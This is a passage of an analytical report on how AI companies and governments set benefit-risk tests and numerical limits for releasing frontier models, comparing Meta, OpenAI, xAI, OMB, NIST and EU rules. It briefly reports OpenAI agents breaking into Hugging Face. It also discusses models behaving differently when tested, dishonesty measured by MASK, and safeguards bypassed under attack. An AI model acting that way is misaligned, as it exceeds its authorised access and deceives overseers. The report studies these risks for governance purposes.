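Averaging over the range can lead to either decision, depending on how the analyst weights the probabilities. An analyst who considers every probability in the range equally likely gets an average of about 0.5% and an expected harm of $50 billion, so the company should withhold the model. Another might think the true figure is as likely to lie between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.1% and 1%. The average is then about 0.145% and the expected harm $14.5 billion, so the company should release it. Both analysts have the same range and data, and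 no uplift trial could show which assumption is right.

The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If the worst outcome killed all 8 billion people alive, the break-even probability would fall to 1 in 4 million, even without counting future generations. Jones's society could accept far higher risks because everyone stood to gain from a transformed economy, whereas a single release that brings $20 billion is worth about $2.50 per person.

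### Whose benefits, and whose risk

The $20 billion may misstate the public benefit if it comes from a sales forecast. Suppose that $15 billion of the revenue would come from customers switching from an equally good rival product. That money would only move from one company to another, so the benefit to society is $5 billion and the break-even probability falls to 0.05%. A sales forecast can also understate the benefit. If users gain $60 billion more than they pay, the benefit is $80 billion and the break-even probability rises to 0.8%. A company therefore needs at least a rough estimate of consumer surplus before it can treat revenue as a benefit to the public.

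A release with a positive total can also distribute its benefits and harms unfairly. In Jones's model, everyone gains from the growth and faces the danger, but a company's shareholders and customers may gain from a release while the victims of an attack get nothing. Regulators in other industries deal with this by limiting the risk to each person as well as the total risk. Koessler and colleagues add that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are especially vulnerable, as in schools and hospitals.

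A limit on each person's risk could change the verdict on the hypothetical release. At the break-even probability of 0.2%, a million deaths spread evenly across the world would give each person a 1 in 4 million chance of dying, which the British nuclear regulator would have called broadly acceptable. If all the deaths occurred in one city of 10 million people, the total expected harm would be the same, but each resident would face a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, twice the most that the regulator would allow for any member of the public.

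A related problem is that poor people would count for less if analysts valued each life by what that person would pay to avoid danger. In Jones's model with γ at 2, a year of life for someone with half the average consumption is worth about a fifth as much in dollars as a year for someone with average consumption. Valuing every life at $10 million avoids this, but it is an ethical choice that analysts have to defend.

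Harms left out of the calculation count as zero. The $500 billion estimate for cybercrime excludes stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations because they are hard to measure. A company that added up its risks in dollars today could include cyberattacks but would have no defensible figure for biological weapons, which may be the worse danger. OMB suggested threshold analysis for effects without a price. Under that approach, the analyst who estimated an expected harm of $14.5 billion can approve the release only if the omitted harms total less than $5.5 billion.

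### When the company cannot undo a release

Besides releasing a model now or never, a company can wait, test further and decide later. A simple comparison of benefits and harms leaves out this option. Waiting is most valuable when a release can't be undone, as when anyone can download the model's weights.

On the assumptions of the analyst who favoured release, there is still about a 23% chance that the true probability lies above the break-even point. If more testing could reveal the true probability, the company would release the model only when it was safe enough, and the expected net benefit would rise from $5.5 billion to about $12.5 billion. Testing would therefore be worth a delay that cost up to $7 billion, even though an immediate release already passes the benefit-risk test. Real tests provide much less information than this, so they would justify a shorter delay.

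A company that keeps the model on its own computers has less reason to delay release, because it can withdraw access if harms build up gradually. That doesn't help if the first serious misuse is catastrophic. Koessler and colleagues recommend a stricter limit for severe and irreversible harms, to leave a margin of safety.

Delay can also lead to deaths, as Kalra and Groves found in their study of driverless cars. This argument has some force for AI because, in Jones's results, longer lives justified far more risk than faster growth did. But it applies only to a model that would speed up medical progress, so a company that relied on it would need evidence about that model rather than AI in general.

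### Whether a bad number is better than none

Most people who ask for numerical risk estimates know that the first ones will be poor. Campos and colleagues argued that a company that states no risk limit still implies one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot see it or object to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* adds that experts can work together to correct and improve a numerical estimate, which they cannot do with purely verbal assessments. Nuclear power and other dangerous industries also moved from verbal to numerical risk assessments over time.

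An unreliable estimate can do harm if people trust it. Koessler and colleagues warned that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want and make it look more credible than it is. The analysts in the example could have produced professional-looking reports with opposite recommendations.

Estimates of the most extreme risk vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisers of an event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question and got a mean of 50.5%, though people who attend a talk on the subject are probably more worried than most.

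Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In its survey, the experts least familiar with the arguments about AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to study the subject.

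The wording of a question may also affect the answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people who expect disaster. His objection is a good reason not to put the 5% into a release calculation. The figure also covers all future AI, so it would be the wrong input for a decision about one system even if every expert agreed on it.

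Numerical estimates are most useful when every value in their range leads to the same decision. If the experts had put the probability of catastrophe from the hypothetical release at 0.0001% to 0.01%, the expected harm would have been at most $1 billion, and the company could have released the model without a more precise estimate. If the range includes the break-even point, as it did in the example, the calculation cannot justify a release. It can still show which estimate most needs improving, which in this case is the probability of catastrophe, because its range spans a factor of 1,000.

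### How much risk the public would accept

If experts cannot settle the limit, a regulator might ask the people who would bear the risk. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) found that 65% of 3,543 Australian adults held that view in October 2025, up 8 percentage points from 2023. One in four thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years. In *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a survey by the Safe AI Campaign, which wants stricter rules, a smaller share, 46%, thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

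These polls measure how people feel about AI overall, not how much risk they would accept. University of Queensland researchers came closer by asking 933 Australians how safe AI should be, and 94% expected it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (UQ News, 2026). Flying carries a 1 in 30 million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. Expert forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher, or about 600,000 deaths a year, and AI experts put it 30,000 times higher.

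The aviation standard is much stricter than the break-even rule. At a probability of 0.2%, the hypothetical release would cause 2,000 expected deaths, about 13 times as many as commercial aviation causes in a year. Matching aviation would require a probability of at most 0.015%, and even then that one release would use up the allowance for all AI systems worldwide.

People may ask for less safety once they learn what they would give up for it. The Queensland result, as reported, does not include any lost or delayed benefit, such as a medical treatment that arrives years later. A better survey would describe a specific release, its likely benefits and the range of estimates for its harms, and ask people whether they would allow it.

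## 2025 to 2026: what company frameworks say about benefits and numerical limits

Surveys can show roughly how safe people want AI to be, but the companies that build the models have largely decided how safe they must be. By December 2025, twelve of these companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares on nine elements. All twelve promise safeguards on released models, and nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, state conditions only for halting a release.

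The nine elements do not include an assessment of benefits. Numerical limits are also uncommon. METR found that xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies.

Three company frameworks differ in how they treat benefits and numerical limits: Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier version in April 2026; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version; and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), last updated that August.

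| Question | Meta (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | xAI (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do benefits enter the decision? | Meta records them at the planning stage and calls them important, but its release test concerns only risk | They are not among the factors OpenAI lists for judging whether safeguards are sufficient | They "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark" |
| Is any limit numerical? | Example scores for hacking, refusals and honesty | A definition of severe harm, with no maximum probability | Two pass marks, for refusals and honesty |
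| Who decides? | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The chief executive or a person he designates, whom the board can overrule | xAI names nobody |
| May the bar move if a rival releases first? | No explicit clause | Yes, on three conditions | No explicit clause |

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon describe their limits in words rather than numbers. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons is worded most like a limit on expected harm. A model crosses it if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind does not define "severe" with a number. Microsoft rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk. It prefers verbal thresholds because they "offer important flexibility" while the science is young.

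The tests these companies apply after adding safeguards are equally open to interpretation, so two careful reviewers could apply the same test to the same model and disagree. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks".

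### Meta: from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

*Our Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta's February 2025 announcement of its first framework, said the framework "takes into account the benefits of the technology we're developing". In the framework itself, Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model that reached the critical risk level if it could not reduce the risk. Below that level, it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release a model. British nuclear regulators had similarly set a ceiling on risk and weighed benefits and risks below it.

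Meta defined the levels by threat scenarios, which describe how a catastrophe could happen, such as a small group with little training making a known biological weapon. In 2025 a model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that specific model. In 2026 Meta lowered the main standard to "substantially contribute", which requires only that the model be a material factor, and changed what happens at each level.

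| Level before safeguards | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop development" until Meta has identified adequate safeguards | "Develop with Mitigations", and only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High | "Do not release", and reduce the risk to moderate | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (2025), moderate or lower (2026) | "Release" | "Deploy" |

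The labels have softened more than the rules. Meta's 2025 framework already allowed it to resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. The 2026 framework also requires Meta to put those safeguards in place and validate them first. Meta still can't release a model as planned if it can't make it safe enough for that release, but it could change the plan, for example by hosting the model instead of publishing its weights.

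The phrase "within acceptable levels" is harder to interpret because Meta uses it in its table of thresholds without defining it. In the explanation that follows, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. "Acceptable" has a fairly clear meaning if that explanation defines it, but if the table stands alone, Meta can decide what is acceptable when the case arises.

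Before releasing a model, Meta writes down its release plan and the model's expected capabilities, uses and benefits. It uses these notes to choose similar models for comparison. Testers then examine a version without safeguards, and the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level. Once the safeguards are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. One of the two executives then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

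At the planning stage, Meta uses the expected benefits to find comparable models and does not weigh them against a harm. The benefits come up again in three places.

Meta's framework has a short section on assessing benefits, most of which explains why they are hard to measure. Benefits and risks emerge gradually and on different timescales. The value of a scientific advance is hard to separate from other causes, and even a gain in revenue or productivity doesn't show how much it matters to society. Meta concludes that it should consider benefits anyway, partly to choose safeguards that don't destroy them. It doesn't assign this work to anyone or set a method for it, and its detailed list of what the public report on each model will contain doesn't include benefits.

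Meta's framework gives benefits a more definite role in cybersecurity. If a model reaches the threshold for hacking ability, Meta promises to study how much it would help defenders and attackers, and to consider giving defenders access that others don't get. In biology, Meta sees potential benefits in letting trusted researchers use a model with fewer restrictions.

Benefits can therefore affect who gets a model and which safeguards it has. They cannot justify a high residual risk, and a model can pass without offering any particular benefit. Version 2 omits the 2025 promise to consider both risks and benefits below the critical level, and Meta's change log does not list the removal. But Meta says that final decisions on models at the lowest level "may also consider additional factors" from outside the framework, which could include benefits, commercial interests or other kinds of harm.

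### xAI's two pass marks

xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. MASK compares what a model says when asked a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie.

The restricted questions come from an internal set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI tries to block detailed help with five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon: planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining or producing the dangerous material, understanding how to alter a pathogen, and doing the laboratory work. Filters scan conversations for these topics and stop the model from answering.

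xAI also lists four public benchmarks of dangerous ability, but gives no pass mark for any of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical problems in a virology laboratory |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail |
| Cybench | 40 professional-level hacking exercises |

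xAI had no numerical limit for cyberattacks either. Outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional at realistic attacks, so it relied on training and instructing them to refuse clearly criminal requests. It planned to add more thresholds later.

A pass on the restricted questions would show that the safeguards usually work on questions like those in the set. The strength of this evidence would depend on the number of questions, which xAI does not give. If a model answered 4 out of 100, it would pass with a rate of 4%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 10%. Even if a model answered none, testers would need to ask at least 59 questions to be 95% confident that its true rate was below 5%.

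Even when the rate is measured precisely, the probability of harm also depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose an attacker needs one useful answer on each of xAI's five steps, and each attempt has a 4% chance of getting through. With one attempt per step, the chance of getting all five answers is about 1 in 10 million. With 20 independent attempts per step, it rises to about 1 in 18. The pass mark is the same in both cases, but the number of attempts depends on the attacker's persistence and on how quickly xAI notices and blocks the account.

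The attacker would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid the police. The pass mark also leaves out other factors that affect expected harm, such as how many people try. A model with a 4% answer rate and ten malicious users poses much less risk than the same model with ten thousand.

The honesty threshold is lenient by comparison, since a model that was dishonest in 49 of 100 MASK tests would pass. xAI uses the result as a sign of how likely a model is to escape human control, but acknowledges that realistic tests are hard to build and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

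xAI also leaves itself room to release a model that does badly on a benchmark. It considers it "conceivable" that the expected benefits of some kinds of release would outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that goes only to trusted parties, because it would help defenders more than attackers or would "reduce the overall number of catastrophic events". This is a net-benefit test like the one for driverless cars, but without their crash records. xAI does not explain how it would estimate the catastrophes prevented, or who would check the estimate.

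xAI's emergency plans include a similar judgement. The company may temporarily shut down a system that would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. The word "unjustifiably" implies that some increase could be justified, but xAI does not say what would justify it.

### What the numbers measure

Meta uses numbers for more purposes than xAI does, including to decide when to run harder tests. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not release it until testers have tried it on realistic attacks. If all the exercises in a category were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only 13% of attempts would reach that mark. A low trigger makes sense here because a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

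The rating then depends on the results of the realistic attacks. One example of a high-risk result is breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish, within ten attempts, without setting off standard alarms. Another is working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

Other numerical limits apply to safeguards. Meta's example criterion uses BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. It requires a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods to bypass its safeguards. A model could meet this criterion and still give unsafe answers to one question in five, and to three in five under attack. That is hard to reconcile with the "reliable refusal" that Meta requires in the same passage, although Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise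 them for more dangerous models.

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 looks four times as strict as Meta's 1 in 5, but the comparison means little because the companies use different questions. A company can lower its rate by choosing questions that are easier to recognise as dangerous. Meta also expects at least 40% on MASK from sufficiently capable models without specifying which MASK score it means, so outsiders cannot tell whether this is stricter than xAI's rule.

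A third group of numbers defines which harms count as severe. OpenAI has two such definitions because in May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union.

| Definition | Deaths | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*: "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands of people | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
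| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*: example of "systemic risk" | More than 50 in one incident | $1 billion in one incident |
| xAI: "catastrophic malicious use events" | More than 100 | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Risk Register: "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions of pounds |

The British definition, which the Frontier Model Forum cites for comparison, comes from the government's list of national emergencies. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion would meet OpenAI's second definition but fall well short of its first. The cut-off determines which dangers receive the most demanding review.

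These definitions cover only severity, so none of them is a risk threshold. OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its framework sets no maximum probability. So even an outsider who agreed with its estimates could not work out whether a model should pass.

### OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize"

Under its first framework, OpenAI could release only models it graded "medium" or lower after safeguards. The second version removed the low and medium grades, which OpenAI said had played no practical part in its work. OpenAI can now release a model that reaches the High level once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also meet that standard during development.

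OpenAI's staff first list the ways a dangerous ability could lead to severe harm in the planned release. For each one, they choose safeguards, a method of testing them and a level of performance the safeguards must reach. Their report covers the results, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then recommends release, asks for more tests, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests changes.

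A company could argue that its safeguards are good enough by showing that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch them before they did unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that might cause harm by itself, the company could point to the model's values, its obedience to instructions, human and automated oversight, or limits on what it can access.

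OpenAI dropped the grades after safeguards because it came to regard its earlier method, which repeated the tests of dangerous ability on the protected model, as flawed. Assessing each safeguard separately should reveal more about which protections an attacker could defeat. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version contained "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk.

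*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better organised than the old one, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance. Without one, it argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Judging by the published text, the criticism is fair. OpenAI promises to set a performance level for each safeguard, but it can choose that level for each release, and its examples of suitable tests include no pass marks.

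The second version also narrowed the range of harms in the test. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour, because it thought the problem needed solutions across society and did not meet its criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a response from society did not let OpenAI "off the hook". A year later, OpenAI returned to the subject in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, under the name "harmful manipulation". It described its approach as exploratory and favoured monitoring after release over tests beforehand.

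The 2026 document added a little more structure to the decision. OpenAI will not release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce it sufficiently. The company must record why the risk is acceptable and what could invalidate that justification. It also allows a safety margin, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The document still does not define the acceptable level. OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

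In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In September, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

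By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it reached the public. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes new "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases, so it was accepting a loss of benefits in return for greater confidence, but it did not quantify either.

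### When a rival releases first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

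OpenAI reasons in terms of marginal risk, arguing that its own safeguards can prevent less harm once an attacker can use another system instead. It presents the last condition as a way to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Lowering OpenAI's safeguards adds risk if it lets through attackers whom a rival's safeguards would stop. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 60% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. If the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both models succeeds about 41% of the time. If OpenAI lowers its own figure to 70%, it still stops more attackers than the rival, but the attacker now succeeds 58% of the time. If instead everyone who can defeat OpenAI's safeguards can also defeat the rival's, the attacker's success rate is 40% both before and after the change. OpenAI would therefore need to test the same attacks on both models before it could meet its own first condition.

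The requirement to stay more careful than the rival stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it allows every other company to move towards the least careful one. OpenAI also considers rivals outside this clause, because the Safety Advisory Group routinely takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has to make an announcement only when it formally reduces its requirements, so a rival's release could influence that judgement without the public hearing about it.

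Other companies handle rivals in different ways, often through the baseline against which they measure a model's added danger.

| Company | Baseline for added danger | What a rival's release can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For help to novices with biological or chemical weapons, the tools available in 2021 | The safeguards it requires, on the conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | For weapons, a world without generative AI | Whether it adopts its own protocols, and how strictly it protects a model's weights |
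| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including open-weight models | The measured uplift, which falls when a strong open model appears |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | The measured uplift, if the rival's model counts as an existing tool |
| Meta (2026) | What people could do without general-purpose AI | Nothing explicit |
| xAI | No general baseline, though it may allow answers that an internet search would provide | Nothing explicit |

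Google has the broadest exception. The Frontier Model Forum quotes Google as saying that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt ...". Google argues that some protections have much less social value if only one company applies them. It may also relax security for a model that is no more capable than widely available ones, provided those models have not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". That condition works poorly for slow or hidden harms. A weapons project that began with an open model might not be discovered for years, and until then the model would look safe.

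At Microsoft and Amazon, the bar for release can change without a special clause. If a rival publishes a powerful open model, the next model from either company adds less to what people can already do, so it may score lower for uplift even if its abilities are unchanged. The company would have no rule change to announce. OpenAI's clause looks like a bigger concession, but it is more visible and has stricter conditions.

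Meta has moved in the other direction. Under its 2025 definition, a model could be critical only if a catastrophe route depended on that particular model. Meta's model could therefore drop below the critical level once another company offered a model with the same ability. Version 2 mostly removes this loophole because the test is now whether the model is a material factor. Meta also changed its test for whether a harm is new. It used to ask whether people could already cause the harm with existing tools, which could include a rival's AI model. It now asks whether they could do so "without access to general-purpose AI".

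### Who accepts the remaining risk

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a person he designates makes all "go/no-go decisions" and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without the group's participation. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Meta's 2025 framework left the release decision to an unnamed "leadership team". The new version names two executives, which makes responsibility clearer, but one of them supervises the other. The two also assign a model's initial risk level and decide whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Meta's board oversees compliance. xAI says it assigns named risks to "risk owners", but it does not identify anyone with authority to approve or stop a release.

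All three companies let employees report violations and promise to protect them from retaliation. This may help enforce the rules, but it does not give outsiders a say in how much risk the rules allow. The FDA, by contrast, can reject a drug even if the company believes it is worth the risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, lists the balance between risks and benefits as unfinished work. It says that developers can be open about their thresholds and how they decide, but that determining which trade-offs are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse", a range of stakeholders and suitable institutions. It proposes no procedure or deadline for companies to involve them.

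## 2023 to 2026: release tests written by governments

The clearest benefit-risk test any government has written for AI covers that government's own use of it. In March 2024 the White House budget office (OMB) told US federal agencies not to use certain AI systems unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. Rules for the models that companies release are less direct. Some depend on whether a risk is acceptable or unreasonable, and others only require the company to disclose it.

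### The test for US agencies

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called M-24-10, set minimum practices for AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The practices did not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

An agency first had to state the system's purpose and expected benefit, preferably with a measure that staff could check later, such as lower costs, shorter waits or less danger to life. If quantifying the benefit wasn't feasible, the agency had to explain why it expected a good outcome and why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It then had to set out the risks, the people most affected and the ways the system could fail. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the agency should not use the system.

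The agency also had to test the system under realistic conditions, and should drop it if the results didn't show the expected benefits and adequate control of the risks. An office or board not directly involved in building the system then checked that the benefits outweighed the risks. Staff had to repeat the review at least once a year. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make existing systems comply or stop using them, though OMB could extend the deadline by up to a year.

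OMB did not define "meaningfully". Suppose an agency uses AI to sort disability claims. The system shortens the wait for 100,000 applicants by 20 days each but wrongly rejects 200 more eligible people. It saves 2 million days of waiting, or 10,000 days for each additional wrongful rejection. An official who considers a wrongful rejection as bad as 5,000 days of waiting would conclude that the benefits are twice the harms. M-24-10 gave no guidance on whether twice was enough to count as "meaningfully", but it did require someone to make the comparison and show it to a reviewer.

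An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these requirements for a particular system. The officer had to conclude in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

### What OMB changed in 2025

In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum kept much of the paperwork but dropped the instruction to reject a system whose benefits don't meaningfully outweigh its risks.

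| Step | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | The agency states it, with metrics or a qualitative analysis | The same, compared with the agency's existing process |
| Weighing | The agency should not use the system unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | The minimum practices contain no such rule |
| Independent reviewer | Checks that benefits outweigh risks | Reports concerns and gaps to the person accepting the risk |
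| Final decision | Part of the agency's release or oversight process | A named individual signs to accept the risk |
| Pilots | A recommended last stage of testing | Exempt from the minimum practices if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

The signature makes one person answerable for the decision more clearly than M-24-10 did. But an official can now accept a risk without concluding that the system's benefits outweigh it. M-25-21 still requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system, meaning one with significant effects on rights or safety, if the agency can't properly mitigate the risks.

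M-25-21 also improved the assessment in one respect, by requiring agencies to consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it. Keeping a slow manual process may leave people waiting for money or medical care, and a test that counts only the dangers of the new system would miss that harm.

The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had also found that agencies and their suppliers struggled to navigate the growing body of AI guidance, especially when deciding at what stage of a purchase to assess the risks. The federation described the new memorandum as more flexible and driven more by individual agencies.

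Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and both memoranda require them to release summaries of their waivers. They must also publish summaries of decisions that a system on OMB's list of presumed risky uses doesn't need the safeguards. Agencies only have to make the impact assessment, which sets out a system's benefits and risks, available to OMB. The published records can show which systems an agency considers risky and which requirements it has waived, but they don't have to include its reasons for thinking a system was worth the risk. It is therefore hard to tell from them how often the 2024 test stopped a system.

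### NIST's go/no-go decision

OMB had encouraged agencies to draw on the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and applies to companies as well as government.

NIST divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. In the mapping stage, an organisation describes the system's purpose and setting and examines its potential benefits and costs. It should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. After measuring the risks, it judges whether the system achieves its purpose and decides again whether to proceed. Deciding twice is better than deciding once because an early refusal wastes little work and the later decision can use test results.

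NIST advises organisations to stop safely when a risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present. It does not say how much risk they should tolerate. Two companies could therefore follow the whole framework, find the same benefits and risks, and make opposite decisions.

### "Acceptable" risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a test for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people for credit. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, a provider must remove or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design, add controls for the risks it can't remove, and give users the information and training they need. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable".

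The AI Act's risk management procedure resembles the one for medical devices, but a device manufacturer must weigh the remaining risk against the benefit to patients. The Act's article on risk management requires no such comparison, and the provider makes the initial judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider might argue that people accept more risk from a more useful product, as Starr found in 1969. It would have a stronger case if it argued that reducing a risk further would destroy the system's benefits.

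The Act sets separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. The developer must assess and mitigate that risk, and can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

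### The Code of Practice, step by step

The part of the Code on severe risks, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out a sequence of steps for developers to follow before releasing a model.

The developer first defines risk tiers in its safety framework. The tiers are based on dangerous capabilities, but may also include a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also forecast when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

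The developer then identifies the risks of the particular model and estimates the probability and severity of each. The estimates may be numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or labels such as "moderate".

Next, the developer compares the results with the tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests failed to bring out its full ability, or that attackers will defeat the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at a test score of 50% and a new model scores 42%. If earlier tests understated ability by 5 points, and later improvements could plausibly add 10, the developer should plan for a score of 57% and treat the model as having reached the tier. Under the Code, the developer chooses the size of the margin and must explain it.

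The developer may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also withhold the model, restrict access to it, or recall it. For signatories, this turns the promise that 16 companies made in Seoul into a procedure that a regulator can inspect.

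Before releasing a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision to release it. The report must state the conditions under which the justification would fail, and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision. That is more than most company frameworks promise to disclose, although the public may see only a summary. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. Under the AI Act, the Commission can later ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

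#### Comparison with a safer model

A developer can avoid some scrutiny by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one for a given risk. It must show that the older model meets the Code's criteria for a "safe reference model" and that the new one meets separate criteria for similarity. It then doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the new model to look for that risk after release. If the new model is similarly safe overall, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. The developer must still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

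Like the comparison rule for American medical devices, this saves work but carries forward any mistake in the original assessment. If testers missed a danger in the reference model, the developer may miss it again in the successor, which fewer outsiders examine.

The Code doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. The reasoning is that the marginal risk is small, because a thief could download a better model instead.

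#### Whether benefits may count

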